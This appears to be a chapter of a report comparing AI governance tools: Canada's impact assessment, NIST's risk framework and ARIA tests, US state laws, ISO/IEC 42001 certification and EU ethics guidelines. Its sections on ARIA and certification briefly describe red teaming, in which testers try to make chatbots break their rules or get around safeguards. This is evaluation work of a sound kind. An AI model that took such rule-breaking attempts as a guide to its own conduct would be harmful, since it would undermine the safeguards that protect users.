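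The Secretariat oversees compliance and helps departments interpret the questions, and departments should be ready to show evidence for their answers. Under the 2024 draft, the assistant deputy minister would also send the Secretariat a pre-launch summary of how the system is fair and effective. This would involve someone outside the department at every level, although the department would still write the summary. Publication is a further check because it lets outsiders see the tensions in IRCC's answers. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reported that the Secretariat's team calls the AIA a work in progress.

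### Reuse and the national standard

Canada releases the questionnaire's code under the MIT License, so other governments can copy and modify it. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page offers the code to public bodies in Latin America and the Caribbean, but this doesn't show that any government has adapted it. The page lists version 0.10.0, which predates the 2025 changes. A government that adapts the tool would also need to replace the Canadian approval ranks and legal duties with its own, because a score has no effect without rules attached to each level.

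Canada also has a national standard on the ethical design and use of automated decision systems, CAN/CIOSC 101. The CIO Strategy Council, a Canadian standards developer, published it in 2019, the year the Directive took effect. It became CAN/DGSI 101 after the council reorganised as the Digital Governance Council. The standard is voluntary and open to companies, whereas the Directive binds only federal departments. The Digital Governance Council took part in the government's 2022 consultations on the Directive, but that doesn't establish that either document took its requirements from the other.

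## A voluntary national framework: the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST, the US agency responsible for measurement science and technical standards, wrote the AI Risk Management Framework for any organisation that builds or uses AI, in any industry. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, which binds federal departments and turns their answers into a score, the framework is voluntary and gives users no score or certificate. Companies such as Microsoft still organise their own rules around it, and several state legislatures have written it into statutes.

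Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to NIST's *Executive Summary*, the agency issued a public request for information, held three workshops, and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* reports that the work took 18 months and drew on more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. NIST consulted widely but had the final say over the text, whereas international standards go through a vote.

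### What version 1.0 contains

The first part of the framework is about how to think about risk, which NIST treats as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It then lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. In plain terms, a trustworthy system:

- works as intended, and does so consistently
- doesn't endanger people, property or the environment
- withstands attacks and recovers from failures
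- has people who answer for it and are open about it
- produces results that people can explain and make sense of
- protects privacy
- treats people fairly, with harmful bias kept under control

These characteristics are close to the OECD principles, and NIST adapted its definition of an AI system partly from the OECD's 2019 text. The characteristics can conflict. For example, a company that removes personal details from its data to protect privacy may find it harder to check whether its system treats groups equally. NIST expects organisations to settle such conflicts case by case.

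The second part, called the Core, has four functions. Each function is divided into categories, and each category into subcategories. A subcategory is a short statement of an outcome the organisation should reach.

| Function | Categories | Subcategories | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Policies, roles, training, and oversight of suppliers |
| Map | 5 | 18 | The system's purpose and setting, who it could affect, and how |
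| Measure | 4 | 22 | Choosing metrics, testing the system, and tracking risks over time |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | Deciding which risks to treat first, responding to them, and handling incidents |

Govern applies across the whole organisation, while the other three functions can apply to a single system at a particular stage of its life. The 72 subcategories mix process checks with technical tests. Most of the technical tests are in the second category of Measure, which has 13 subcategories on subjects such as safety, security, privacy and fairness. Under these subcategories, the organisation should evaluate the risk and document the result, but the framework doesn't specify which test to run or what result is good enough.

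### From one subcategory to a test plan

NIST's companion Playbook suggests actions for each subcategory. Under subcategory 1.1 of Measure, an organisation should choose ways to measure the risks it identified under Map, starting with the most significant, and document any it won't or can't measure. The Playbook chapter *Measure* suggests a dozen actions for this subcategory.

Suppose an online shop wants to launch a customer service chatbot that answers questions about orders and refunds. Under Map, the team has decided that the worst likely failures are promising refunds the shop doesn't owe, denying refunds it does owe, and revealing one customer's details to another. The suggested actions could then lead to a plan like this, in which the numbers are invented:

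| Suggested action | What the team might do |
|---|---|
| Identify tests that show whether the system is fit for purpose | Put 600 past refund questions to the chatbot and have refund staff mark the answers |
| Define acceptable limits and what to do beyond them | Accept wrong answers to at most 2% of questions; above that, send refund questions to staff |
| Document metrics considered but not used | Record that the team rejected customer satisfaction, because a customer may be delighted by a false promise |
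| Compare performance before and after launch | Have staff mark 200 real conversations every month |
| Document what the team won't measure, and why | Record that nobody will trace customers who gave up without complaining, because the shop can't identify them |

If the chatbot gets 9 of the 600 questions wrong, its error rate is 1.5%, which is within the limit. But with a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 2.8%, so the team can't be confident that the chatbot meets the limit. The error rate could also be much higher for some users than for others. If 60 of the questions were in Spanish and five of the nine errors came from them, the rate would be about 8% in Spanish and under 1% in English. Elsewhere in the chapter, NIST suggests breaking results down by group, looking for concentrations of failures where mistakes have serious consequences, and involving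 assessors who didn't build the system.

The plan is much more specific than the subcategory it came from, and the shop supplied nearly all of the detail. A competitor could set its limit at 10%, document that choice just as carefully, and follow the subcategory equally well.

### Profiles for particular technologies and industries

A profile adapts the framework to a particular use, industry or technology. An organisation can write its own, based on its legal requirements, resources and tolerance for risk. It might describe its current practice in one profile and its goals in another, then work to close the gaps between them.

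NIST also writes profiles for general use. The Generative AI Profile, which it released on 26 July 2024, covers systems that produce text, images and other content. It identifies 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that the system presents confidently |
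| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, or encouragement of self-harm |
| Data privacy | Leaking personal information or working it out from other data |
| Environmental impacts | The resources needed to train and run models |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Worse results for some groups, or output that is too uniform |
| Human-AI configuration | People relying too heavily on a system or treating it as human |
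| Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation on a large scale |
| Information security | Help with hacking, and attacks on the AI system itself |
| Intellectual property | Copying protected work |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Includes sexual images of children and of adults who haven't consented |
| Value chain and component integration | Poorly checked data, models or software from suppliers |

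The profile links more than 200 suggested actions to these risks and to the framework's subcategories. For the shop, the most relevant risk is confabulation, because a customer has good reason to believe an invented refund policy. The profile helps the team notice this risk but, like the Playbook, leaves them to decide what error rate is acceptable.

Two more profiles are at earlier stages. On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. NIST says the profile will point infrastructure operators to specific practices to consider when they use AI, but the concept note only outlines what the profile should cover. The second, the Cyber AI Profile, is in draft. It combines the AI Risk Management Framework with NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework, according to the National Law Review.

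### Crosswalks and zero drafts

NIST's resource centre publishes crosswalks between the framework and other documents, including the management-system standard ISO/IEC 42001, the risk-management guidance ISO/IEC 23894, Singapore's AI Verify and Japan's guidelines for business. The shop's test report, for example, might count towards both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 if an auditor for the standard accepted it.

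In 2025, NIST began its "zero drafts" project, a more direct way of contributing to standards. A zero draft is a text that NIST prepares with public input and then offers to standards bodies as a starting point. Standards committees can spend months producing a first working draft, and many people with useful knowledge don't have the time or money to join them. NIST collects those people's comments before the committee starts work, and the committee can then change the text as much as it likes.

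The first topics included documentation of datasets and models, and testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST published outlines on both for comment during 2025. The project could save time early in the process, but it can't shorten the ballots at the end. It also gives NIST considerable influence over the first version of a text, since a committee can edit a draft more easily than it can start again.

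### ARIA: testing the same application in three ways

NIST has also tried to develop tests that fit the framework. Its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme, ARIA, examines what happens when people use an application, as well as how the underlying model performs. Five organisations submitted seven applications to a pilot, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe. The applications were chatbots for three everyday tasks that stood in for more serious ones:

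- TV Spoilers: discuss a television series without giving away the plot. The spoilers stand in for private, proprietary or dangerous information.
- Meal Planner: suggest food that fits the user's diet and preferences. This represents the risks of personalised AI, such as harmful bias.
- Pathfinder: help plan a trip. This represents the risk that a system confidently states something false.

Each task went through three kinds of testing. In model testing, NIST sent the application a fixed list of prompts, including a request for a barbecue recipe for someone with a nut allergy. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, for instance by getting it to suggest a drive from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people used it for their own purposes, then filled in a questionnaire.

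An application could break its rules by giving out prohibited information or by withholding permitted information, so a developer could not get a perfect result with a chatbot that refused every question.

Seven annotators then labelled 508 of the conversations. NIST (2025) gives two counts of their judgements on whether an application broke its rules. The larger set has 185 violations, 445 cases without one, and 111 where the annotators couldn't tell. A smaller set, which NIST calls calibrated, has 49 violations and 218 cases without one. These counts don't show how often the chatbots would fail in ordinary use, because many of the conversations were deliberate attacks and more than one annotator could label the same conversation. But the 111 undecided judgements show that trained people often couldn't decide whether a chatbot had broken its rules, even rules as simple as "no spoilers".

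### How ARIA calculates a score

ARIA combines the annotators' labels and the users' answers into a Contextual Robustness Index, a score from 0 to 10 where higher means more risk. The design covers ten dimensions, including the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, according to Fenwick & West's *NIST Releases Overview of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The pilot's example results cover only one dimension, validity and reliability.

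The calculation uses a measurement tree, which *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) defines formally. The data are at the bottom, and each point above summarises the points below it using a rule the designers choose. For example, suppose the data are two pairs of results, (1, 3) and (2, 2). Averaging turns both pairs into 2 and gives a final score of 2. Taking the highest value turns the pairs into 3 and 2 and gives a final score of 3.

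NIST published example scores for three applications:

| Type of testing | Application A (Pathfinder) | Application B (TV Spoilers) | Application C (Meal Planner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **Overall** | **2.88** | **4.29** | **6.30** |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each is a different application doing a different task, but comparisons within a column are useful. Application C had its worst results on the fixed prompts and its best with ordinary users, so a company that relied on user trials alone would have missed most of the problem. Application B, by contrast, showed more risk in field testing than in model testing. These differences support NIST's case for using several methods.

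Each column's overall score is the highest of the three scores above it. This rule is cautious, but it makes the result depend heavily on one kind of test. Application C's 6.30 comes entirely from how annotators judged its answers in model testing, and NIST's list for that task has only eight prompts.

The rules lower in the tree also affect the scores. The five questionnaire items for Application B's field test scored 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0, and the tree uses their median, 5.00. Using their average, 3.33, would have lowered the field-testing score to about 3.46 and the overall score from 4.29 to 3.55, with no change in how the chatbot behaved. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that such choices can affect the outcome, but argue that the tree at least makes them visible, unlike a single number on a leaderboard. They also consider the trees better suited to describing systems than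 to comparing them until researchers have a good way to calculate the uncertainty.

The pilot showed that its method can put the three kinds of evidence into one structure, but it didn't establish a score at which an application is safe. NIST plans to work on measuring uncertainty and on weighting some indicators more than others. It also lists a planning manual for organisations that want to run ARIA-style evaluations themselves.

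### Newer guidance on evaluation

NIST has since developed evaluations in two directions, one of which helps organisations design tests for their own circumstances. In August 2026 it released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method for turning an organisation's goals into a set of test events and tools. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. The shop could use it to combine its refund questions, red teaming and monthly checks into one evaluation. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026.

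NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which began in July 2026, takes the other direction and gives every developer the same test. It runs volunteers' models on data the developers haven't seen, in an environment NIST controls. Its first three tasks involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. Because every model is tested on the same data and scored with the same metrics, NIST (2026) can tell developers how their models compare with others, which wasn't possible with ARIA's example scores. With the data kept secret, a model also can't score well by having been trained on the answers. The disadvantage is that a model's good score on genomics images is little help in judging a particular hospital's use of it.

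NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute, works on evaluating language models. In January 2026 it published draft practices for automated benchmarks, which cover choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose of the evaluation, running it, and reporting the results. A NIST report on evaluation statistics, published the following month, distinguished a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its expected accuracy on the wider range of similar questions the benchmark represents. Buyers usually want to know the expected accuracy, which is less certain because a different selection of questions could have given a different result.

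### State laws that give credit for following it

The framework is voluntary under federal law, but a state can attach legal consequences to it, as Texas did in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intention of, for example, encouraging people to harm themselves or discriminating unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through an internal review while substantially complying with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk framework. Discovering the violation through testing, including red teaming, can also provide a defence. These defences offer some protection, but it is limited because a company that never intended the harm may not have broken these prohibitions.

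Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI went further. As passed, it applied to systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit, so it would have covered the shortlisting tool described earlier. An employer using the tool needed a risk management programme, and NIST's framework was one of the documents for judging whether that programme was reasonable. A company could also defend itself by proving to the attorney general that it had found and fixed a violation and was otherwise complying with the latest version of the framework, with ISO/IEC 42001 or with an equivalent.

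In August 2025, Colorado's legislature moved the start date of the Colorado act from February to June 2026, and lawmakers continued to debate replacing the act's main duties. The 2024 text is therefore useful as an example of how a statute can refer to the framework, but not as a guide to what companies in Colorado must do now.

Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act takes a lighter approach. If an AI system controls a critical infrastructure facility, whoever deploys it must write a risk management policy, taking into account NIST's framework or another recognised one.

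Under any of these laws, a company can't use a certificate to prove compliance, because NIST doesn't certify anyone and didn't write the subcategories as legal requirements. The company would have to show its records, such as the shop's test plan and results, and persuade an official or a court that they were enough.

### The objection that it has no pass marks

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, argues that this difficulty reflects a basic fault in the framework. NIST sets no thresholds or decision rules, so an organisation can follow the whole framework and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. Saparning proposes certifying AI systems much as aviation regulators certify aircraft as airworthy. A system would have to reach a threshold score on each of five measures: risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human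 control and auditability. An approved system would receive a digital certificate that the authorities could revoke.

NIST deliberately left these thresholds out because it considers acceptable risk to depend on the use, and on laws and industry norms that change over time. A 2% error rate might be tolerable for a chatbot that answers refund questions but not for one that recommends drug doses, and a national agency can't set a sensible limit for every use. Version 1.0 does tell organisations to stop development or deployment safely if the risk is unacceptable, for instance if severe harm is already happening, but it otherwise leaves them to decide what counts as unacceptable.

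Saparning's proposal has the same problem. Its thresholds vary by jurisdiction and industry, and governments would have to choose them, so it moves the decision from companies to public authorities without saying how much risk is too much. That could still be worthwhile, because a company saves money by tolerating more mistakes, while its customers bear much of the harm.

NIST's argument is a good reason not to set one limit for all AI systems, but a weaker reason for letting each company keep its limit private, which the framework allows. A regulator, insurer or large customer could partly solve this by asking a company for its limit, the reasons for it and the test results. In industries that already have safety rules, the regulator could also set the limit itself and leave the rest of the framework unchanged.

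### The revision

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This clearly affects one category under Govern, which explicitly gives priority to workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. It is less clear whether the instruction covers the executive summary's mentions of "inequitable" outcomes and harm to the planet, or a subcategory under Measure on the environmental impact of training models.

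The administration's main argument is about free speech. It wants AI systems to pursue truth without promoting a social agenda, and it sees government guidance on misinformation as a way of pressuring companies to suppress lawful opinions. This concern has some force because people sincerely disagree about what counts as misinformation. A framework meant for every organisation in the country is also less useful if half of them regard it as partisan.

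The argument against the revision is that the listed subjects include real failures that organisations need to find. A chatbot that invents a refund policy is misinforming customers, whatever the framework calls the problem. The speech recognition systems discussed earlier made nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers, and measuring that gap requires comparing groups. The plan doesn't order NIST to remove fairness from the seven characteristics, so the revised framework could keep tests for these failures under different names. If NIST removed the tests along with the terms, an organisation following the new version could miss failures that the old one would have led it to look for.

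In August 2026, NIST's website still listed the revised version as in progress, with the Playbook to follow once the framework was finished. Some unofficial websites announce an "AI RMF 2.0", but NIST's pages offer only version 1.0. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026) also still used that version for a crosswalk checked in November.

The framework's name may also change. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name*, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The next day, NIST's main topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had the new title but still listed the framework as the AI Risk Management Framework. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that agencies were still applying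 the order unevenly in early December.

A new version could also change state law without a vote in any state. Texas's law refers to the "most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile, and Colorado's 2024 text referred to the "latest version" of the framework. The Action Plan names the framework, not the profile, but the profile relies on the framework's subcategories, and its 12 risks include information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. If NIST rewrites the profile to match, companies in Texas will have to follow the new text or another recognised framework to keep their defence.

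## A certifiable international standard: ISO/IEC 42001

An organisation can have its AI management system certified to ISO/IEC 42001, but not to NIST's framework. ISO and the IEC published the standard in December 2023, and *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes it as the first international standard to set requirements for such a system. It is for any organisation that provides or uses AI, such as a company that sells AI software or a hospital that buys it.

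### What the standard requires

India adopted the standard without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The main requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, under which an organisation must:

- decide which of its AI activities the management system covers, taking into account who has an interest in them (clause 4)
- have top management set an AI policy and assign responsibilities (clause 5)
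- assess risks and impacts, choose controls and set objectives (clause 6)
- provide the resources, skills and records the system needs (clause 7)
- carry out the plans and repeat the assessments at planned intervals or before significant changes (clause 8)
- monitor the results, audit itself and have top management review the findings (clause 9)
- correct failures and deal with their causes (clause 10)

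ISO uses the same clause structure for its other management system standards, including ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. A company that already follows one of these can extend its existing audits and reviews to AI.

For the AI risk assessment, the organisation first writes its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then assesses how each risk could affect the organisation, individuals and society, judges how likely the risk is where that makes sense, and compares the result with the criteria. The standard doesn't prescribe a scoring scale, but repeated assessments should give consistent and comparable results.

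A separate impact assessment examines how the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and society. The organisation must consider the results in its risk assessment. Keeping the assessments separate is useful because a wrongful rejection can matter a great deal to a job applicant without costing the company anything.

The organisation then chooses controls, which are measures that change a risk or keep it in check. Annex A lists 38 of them in nine areas:

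| Area | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Give people a way to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data, tools, computing and skills a system relies on |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess effects on individuals and groups |
| System life cycle | 9 | Define how to test a system, and the criteria |
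| Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| Information for outsiders | 4 | Let people report harm from the system |
| Use | 3 | Keep to the system's intended uses |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities between them |

Most of these controls are process checks. The testing control, for instance, requires an organisation to document its testing criteria but doesn't supply any. Annex B suggests what to include, such as acceptable error rates. If a system misses its criteria, the guidance is to reconsider its intended use or performance requirements, or to manage the shortfall. As with Microsoft's Standard, a failed test doesn't automatically stop a release.

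An organisation doesn't have to use all 38 controls, and it can add its own. It records its choices in a statement of applicability, with a reason for each control it includes or leaves out. It can leave one out, for example, because the risk assessment found no need for it. Management must approve the resulting plan and accept whatever risk remains.

### A small company goes through certification

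Suppose a company with 30 employees sells the shortlisting tool described earlier. The tool is built on a language model that the company licenses from a larger developer and does not train further. A large employer wants to see an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before signing a contract.

The company first sets the scope, which includes the design, sale and support of the shortlisting tool but not the chatbot on its own website. Next it does a gap analysis, comparing what it already does with the standard. The standard doesn't require this step by name, but it is a practical way to find missing work before paying an auditor. The company finds that it tests every release but hasn't written down what counts as a pass, and that rejected applicants have no way to report a problem.

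After fixing these gaps and completing its assessments, the company writes its statement of applicability. Four of the entries might look like this:

| Control | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assess effects on individuals and groups | Include | The tool influences who gets an interview |
| Let people report harm | Include | Rejected applicants aren't customers and have no other contact with the company |
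| Check suppliers | Include | The tool depends on another developer's model |
| Set criteria and methods for preparing data | Leave out | The company doesn't train a model |

An auditor could reject the last reason. If the company removes names and photographs from applications before the model reads them, it is preparing data, and mistakes in that step could change who is shortlisted.

A certificate from the model's developer may help with the supplier control. Microsoft, for example, tells customers that they can use Microsoft 365 Copilot's certification in their own compliance assessments. But the developer's certificate can't show how this company uses the model.

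The company now conducts an internal audit. The auditor has to be objective, which is difficult with 30 employees, so the company might hire someone from outside. It can't hire its certifier, because the rules in ISO/IEC (2025) forbid certifiers to carry out a client's internal audit, even under another name, or to advise the client on AI management. Top management then reviews the audit results and decides what to improve.

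The certifier's first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors review the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the company does what its documents describe. For example, they might pick three releases and find that nobody approved one of them. The company would have to correct this and deal with the cause. If the approval was missed because a manager was on holiday, the company might name a deputy.

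A company that wants to withhold source code or raw data from the auditors must tell them before the audit. The certifier then decides whether it can do a proper audit without that material. If it can't, the audit doesn't go ahead until the company grants access.

Once the certifier is satisfied, it issues a three-year certificate. It returns for a smaller surveillance audit each year and a fuller one before renewal.

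### What a certificate shows

For example, the certifier LL-C issued *Certificate No. 450027* (2026) to the Danish company Auditdata. The auditors' last day on site was 2 April 2026, and LL-C decided to certify the company a week later. The certificate runs until 8 April 2029, and the first surveillance audit is due by 9 April 2027.

The certificate's scope covers Auditdata's use of AI in consulting, in internal processes, and "to support software development, operation, and continual improvement of products". It doesn't clearly cover AI features inside the products, so a buyer who cares about those would have to ask. The certificate also gives the version and date of the statement of applicability but doesn't reproduce it, so a reader can't tell which controls Auditdata left out.

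ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, requires the certificate to state that it can't be used to label products, processes or services, because the auditors assessed the organisation's management. Anda Bologa of the policy institute CEPA points out that the certificates held by OpenAI and Anthropic don't guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude.

Auditors look at a company's tests as evidence of how it manages its AI. Microsoft says that when EY assessed Microsoft 365 Copilot against the standard, EY considered how the company simulated harms such as attempts to get around safeguards. A customer can reasonably conclude from the certificate that Microsoft has a process for such tests, but can't learn from it how often Copilot failed them.

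This limit matters most when a failure could injure someone. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes a method for AI that controls physical equipment, such as robotaxis. The method leaves the auditor's finding on the management system unchanged and adds a separate diagnosis of the technical system, so that a good result for one can't hide a weakness in the other.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the certificate also doesn't give a company the EU's presumption of conformity. European standards bodies adopted the text unchanged in March 2026 as EN ISO/IEC 42001. The new name could easily mislead a buyer, because not every European standard is a harmonised one. The same bodies wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for quality management under the EU's AI Act.

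### The companion standards

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment but gives little detail on how to run one. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an individual AI system could affect people, society and the environment. It covers allocating responsibilities, recording the results, getting approval and reviewing the assessment later. The shortlisting company could use it to plan its assessment but couldn't get certified against it (*Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025).

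ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the certifiers. ISO (2025) describes it as an addition to the general rules for certifying management systems. It bans certifiers from consulting for their clients and requires each auditor to have at least four years' work experience in IT or data protection, and at least one year related to AI. The audit team must also know the client's technology and the risks of bias and poor data.

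Experienced auditors are still scarce, so ISO/IEC 42006 has a transition period. Through 2027, an audit team leader can substitute three information security audits for the three AI management audits otherwise required. A buyer who plans to use AI for a high-risk purpose might therefore ask who led the audit.

SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, has also published technical documents that help with the tests themselves. ISO/IEC TR 24027 covers bias in AI systems and in decisions people make using them. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 gives an overview of ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well they perform on unusual or altered inputs. A second part sets out a methodology. ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers the performance of systems that sort things into classes, such as "shortlist" and "reject".

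ISO/IEC 42001 refers to TS 4213 in an example about the F1 score, a measure that falls when a system makes either kind of mistake. For the shortlisting tool, the formula is:

F1 = 2 × qualified people shortlisted ÷ (2 × qualified people shortlisted + unqualified people shortlisted + qualified people rejected)

At the tool's earlier rates (80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones), 1,000 applicants from each of the two groups would give these results:

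| | Qualified, shortlisted | Unqualified, shortlisted | Qualified, rejected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group with 50% qualified | 400 | 50 | 100 | 0.84 |
| Group with 30% qualified | 240 | 70 | 60 | 0.79 |
| Both groups | 640 | 120 | 160 | 0.82 |

If the company sets its minimum F1 at 0.80, the tool passes overall but fails for the second group, even though its error rates are the same for both groups. The company decides whether 0.80 is the right minimum, whether to apply it to each group, and whether F1 is a suitable measure. An auditor can ask for the reasons behind these choices, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum F1.

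### How earlier frameworks reached SC 42

SC 42, part of a joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, wrote ISO/IEC 42001 and all of these companion documents. It meets in full twice a year. The hosts of its April 2026 meeting in Singapore expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts, according to *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a press release from the government agencies IMDA and Enterprise Singapore.

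Some of the material in ISO/IEC 42001 came from SC 42's earlier work. *The Role of International Standards in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2022), a presentation by Cyprus's standards body, CYS, lists bias, ethics and neural network robustness in the committee's programme. The standard, published a year later, cites the reports on all three in its bibliography. It also takes its definition of a control from ISO's general guidance on risk management.

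NIST's framework had a small influence on the standard. In ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), a note under clause 4 refers readers to the framework for the roles people play in an AI system's life cycle. The note isn't a requirement, so an organisation can ignore it and still be certified. ISO/IEC's work may also have influenced the framework, since NIST made it a priority to align the framework with international standards, including the drafts of 42001 and 42005.

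The crosswalks between the two bodies' documents are weaker evidence, because two committees could easily arrive at the same idea separately. For example, NIST matches its subcategory on adjusting risk management to an organisation's risk tolerance with the ISO/IEC clauses on assessing and treating risk. Another crosswalk on NIST's website, for SC 42's standards on AI life cycles and applications, describes them and the NIST framework as "developed independently", with some shared foundations.

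Companies and governments have contributed more directly. Microsoft, for instance, worked on ISO/IEC 42001. Singapore supplied real examples for SC 42's report on AI use cases and drew on its AI Verify toolkit when it proposed a testing standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8.

### How many organisations have a certificate

The 2024 edition of ISO's annual survey of certificates doesn't give a figure for ISO/IEC 42001. The results, as reproduced by the certifier Global STD (2025), cover 16 standards, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them. ISO/IEC 27001, the much older information security standard, had 96,709 valid certificates. Without a comparable count for ISO/IEC 42001, any claim about the percentage of companies that have adopted it needs a source. It also needs to define "adopted", which could mean anything from buying a copy of the standard to passing an audit.

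*LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for language model applications, calls the evidence on adoption thin because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. Microsoft 365 Copilot gained its certificate in March 2025, according to the announcement *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025). By 2026, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM also had certificates, according to CEPA. The large technology companies' certificates cover only parts of their AI operations.

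More certifiers have also gained accreditation. The British Standards Institution (BSI) was the first to gain it from both the UK and Dutch accreditation bodies, and the American body, ANAB, accredited it in March 2026. ANAB has also accredited the German certifier DQS. BSI describes the market as "crowded", which makes checking certificates more important. Buyers can look up accredited ones in CertSearch, a database from the IAF, the international association of accreditation bodies.

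Governments are helping to spread the standard. Enterprise Singapore leads a programme to adopt it nationally and accredit certifiers. BSI's *SASO is first organization in Saudi Arabia to achieve AIMS certification* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Saudi Arabia's standards body became the first organisation in the country to gain a certificate from BSI. Adoption does not show whether certified organisations build better AI. For now, the closest evidence comes from studies of management standards in other fields.

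### One standard for companies of every size

One fair objection is that an organisation chooses much of what the auditor examines. It decides what the management system covers, which controls to apply and how much risk to accept. A large company could certify one well-run product, leave out a riskier one, and advertise the certificate on its home page. Two competitors could also set very different limits for the same kind of mistake, as they could under NIST's framework.

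The defence of these choices is that a standard for every kind of organisation needs them. A dentist's practice that uses AI to book appointments has little need for controls on designing AI systems, and making it adopt them would create paperwork without protecting anyone. Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia told CEPA that prescriptive laws such as the EU's AI Act struggle to keep up with the technology, whereas standards gave his company structure for managing risk. The problem he describes is real, though Synthesia has an obvious interest in flexible rules.

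The defence is stronger for controls than for scope. An organisation must justify each control it leaves out, and a competent auditor can reject a bad justification. It must meet clauses 4 to 10 in any case. But a narrow scope can be legitimate and still mislead a customer who sees only the certificate's title. The standard also lets an organisation decide when it is appropriate to show outsiders its controls, so the customer may have to make access to the statement of applicability a condition of the contract.

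Bologa warns that small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors, especially if they must also follow a European standard. The shortlisting company can write shorter documents than Microsoft, but it still has to pay someone to audit them every year.

ISO/IEC 42006 also allows for certification that covers products. A product certification scheme can take the management certificate into account to avoid repeating work, and add its own requirements for the product. For the shortlisting tool, such a scheme could set a minimum F1 score for every group and have an outside laboratory measure the tool's scores.

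## European Union: from ethics guidelines to a harmonised standard

The European Union started with a set of voluntary ethics guidelines, which were looser than ISO/IEC 42001, and spent seven years turning them first into law and then into technical standards. The first of those standards, EN 18286, gained legal effect in October 2026, but the duties it supports begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

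### The 2019 guidelines and the ALTAI questionnaire

In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 52 experts from universities, companies and civil society to advise it on AI. They published their Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019. The guidelines start from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and derive seven requirements from them, listed in the first column of the table below.

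The guidelines ended with a draft list of questions for teams that build or use AI. From June to December 2019 the group invited organisations to try the list and comment on it through a survey, an online forum and interviews. More than 350 took part. The pilot collected opinions about the questions but didn't compare the systems of teams working with and without the list, so it can't show that the list made anything safer.

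The pilot influenced the law. In a February 2020 white paper, the Commission reported that existing laws already reflected several of the seven requirements, but that in many industries no law specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. All three now have their own articles in the EU's AI Act.

The group published the final questionnaire, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), in July 2020. It asks a team how it defines fairness, whether it consulted the people affected about that definition, and how it measures the result. These questions could help the makers of the shortlisting tool described earlier choose a measure of fairness. But ALTAI has no pass mark, so a team could release its tool whatever its answers were.

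### What the AI Act kept, changed and dropped

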